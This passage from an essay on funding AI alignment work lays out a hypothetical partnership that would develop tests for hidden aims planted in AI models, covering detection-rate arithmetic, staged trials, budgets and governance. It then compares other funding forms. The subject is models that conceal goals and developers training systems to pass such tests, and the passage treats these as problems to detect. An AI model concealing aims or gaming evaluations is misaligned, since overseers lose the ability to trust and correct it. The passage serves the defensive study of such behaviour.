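The false-alarm rate matters because hidden aims may be rare. If 50 of 1,000 models had one, a test that met only the minimum would find 40 but also raise about 48 false alarms among the other 950, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. A test that met the ideal would find about 48 and raise about 10 false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six would be right. A developer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and a pass as reassurance but not proof. If a model passed even the minimum test, the chance that it has a hidden aim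 would fall from 5% to about 1%.

The partnership employs about a dozen people and pays outside teams for most of the research. University groups develop competing methods. A separate contractor plants aims in the models and keeps those aims secret. Evaluators that already work inside AI companies, such as METR or Apollo Research, try the best methods on unreleased systems.

An outside committee reviews each method at the end of every stage:

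| Stage | Months | What a method must do to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1–4 | Find half of the planted aims in small models that anyone can download |
| Blind trial | 5–9 | Meet the profile's minimum accuracy on larger models from the contractor |
| Resistance trial | 10–12 | Lose no more than 10 points when another team tries to defeat it |
| Company trials | 13–18 | Work on unreleased models from at least two developers |

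If half the methods fail at each stage, 16 must start for one to finish. Paying 16 teams $200,000 each, then eight teams $400,000 each, four teams $500,000 each and two teams $1.5 million each would cost $11.4 million. The remaining $6.6 million of the 18-month budget would pay for the staff and preparing the models.

The blind trial needs many models to measure detection rates precisely. If a method found 40 of 50 planted aims, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. If it found 160 of 200, the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%. Methods that pass go into a preliminary public release in month nine, since waiting for the company trials would delay a tool that people could already use.

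The licence lets anyone, including commercial companies, use, copy and change the code. The partnership keeps the current set of planted models private so that developers can't train their systems to pass. It publishes each set when retiring it. Its contracts with AI companies let them remove trade secrets from a report but not block the report. The partnership can tell readers whether a redaction affected its conclusions, as METR already could in one of its reviews of Anthropic. If a company withdraws, the partnership announces the withdrawal and keeps the right to use everything it has learned about testing.

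No single donor can provide more than 25% of the budget, which is $3 million a year. Donors whose wealth depends mainly on AI companies can together provide no more than half, so at least $6 million has to come from elsewhere. AI companies may contribute access and computing time but no cash. The partnership keeps six months' spending in reserve so that it can finish a trial if a donor leaves.

The founding documents include the stopping rule, and the outside committee applies it because employees would lose their jobs if the partnership closed. The committee ends a method that fails the same stage twice. It closes the whole partnership if no method passes the blind trial within a year, if fewer than two developers allow company trials within two years, or if someone else offers a better test for free. Any unspent money then goes back to the donors, and the code and models go to another nonprofit.

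### Choosing between funding forms

A partnership would be a poor way to fund much of the alignment work that lacks customers.

| Form | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Theory and early ideas that nobody can specify | The researcher may finish a paper and leave no usable tool |
| Prize | A clear goal that many teams could reach in different ways | Teams need money before they win |
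| Focused research organisation | One tool or dataset that a full-time team can build in a few years | Someone else must maintain it afterwards |
| Government laboratory | Secret or dangerous information, and tests that the law requires | Political priorities can change |
| Venture-backed company | Software that customers will buy | The company may follow its customers away from the original problem |
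| Partnership | A specified product with several possible methods and assets spread among rival companies | Contracts and reviews take time and money |

Ordinary grants are still best for work such as Bergemann and Morris's study of incentives for AI systems. Nobody could say in advance what would count as success, so stage reviews would mostly waste the researchers' time.

Prizes become more attractive once a blind trial exists, because a sponsor can pay the team whose method finds the most planted aims, and unknown researchers can enter. But a prize needs judges, test models and somebody to maintain the winning entry. A partnership could run a prize as its first stage instead of choosing 16 teams itself.

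A government laboratory has an advantage over a partnership when a test requires secret information about weapons or computer attacks. It can also advise regulators who have the power to demand access, whereas a partnership has to negotiate for it. But governments can withdraw support quickly, as IAVI found when the United States ended ADVANCE, so a laboratory funded by a single government needs firm legal protection. Such a laboratory may also be reluctant to embarrass a company that its government wants to attract.

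A venture-backed company is usually better than a nonprofit at making monitoring software that a bank or hospital would buy, and donors have little reason to fund a competitor.

A focused research organisation is the closest alternative to a partnership. It is a nonprofit whose full-time team spends a fixed term of about five years building one tool or dataset that is too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a startup. One such organisation, the Lean FRO, develops Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical proofs. Its engineers work together on the same software, which is simpler than managing a partnership's contracts with a dozen institutions.

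If researchers already knew the best way to detect hidden aims, a focused research organisation could probably build the test faster and more cheaply than the partnership in the illustration. The partnership is worth its extra cost only if several methods look equally promising, or if rival developers would give a jointly governed body access that they would refuse to a single research team.
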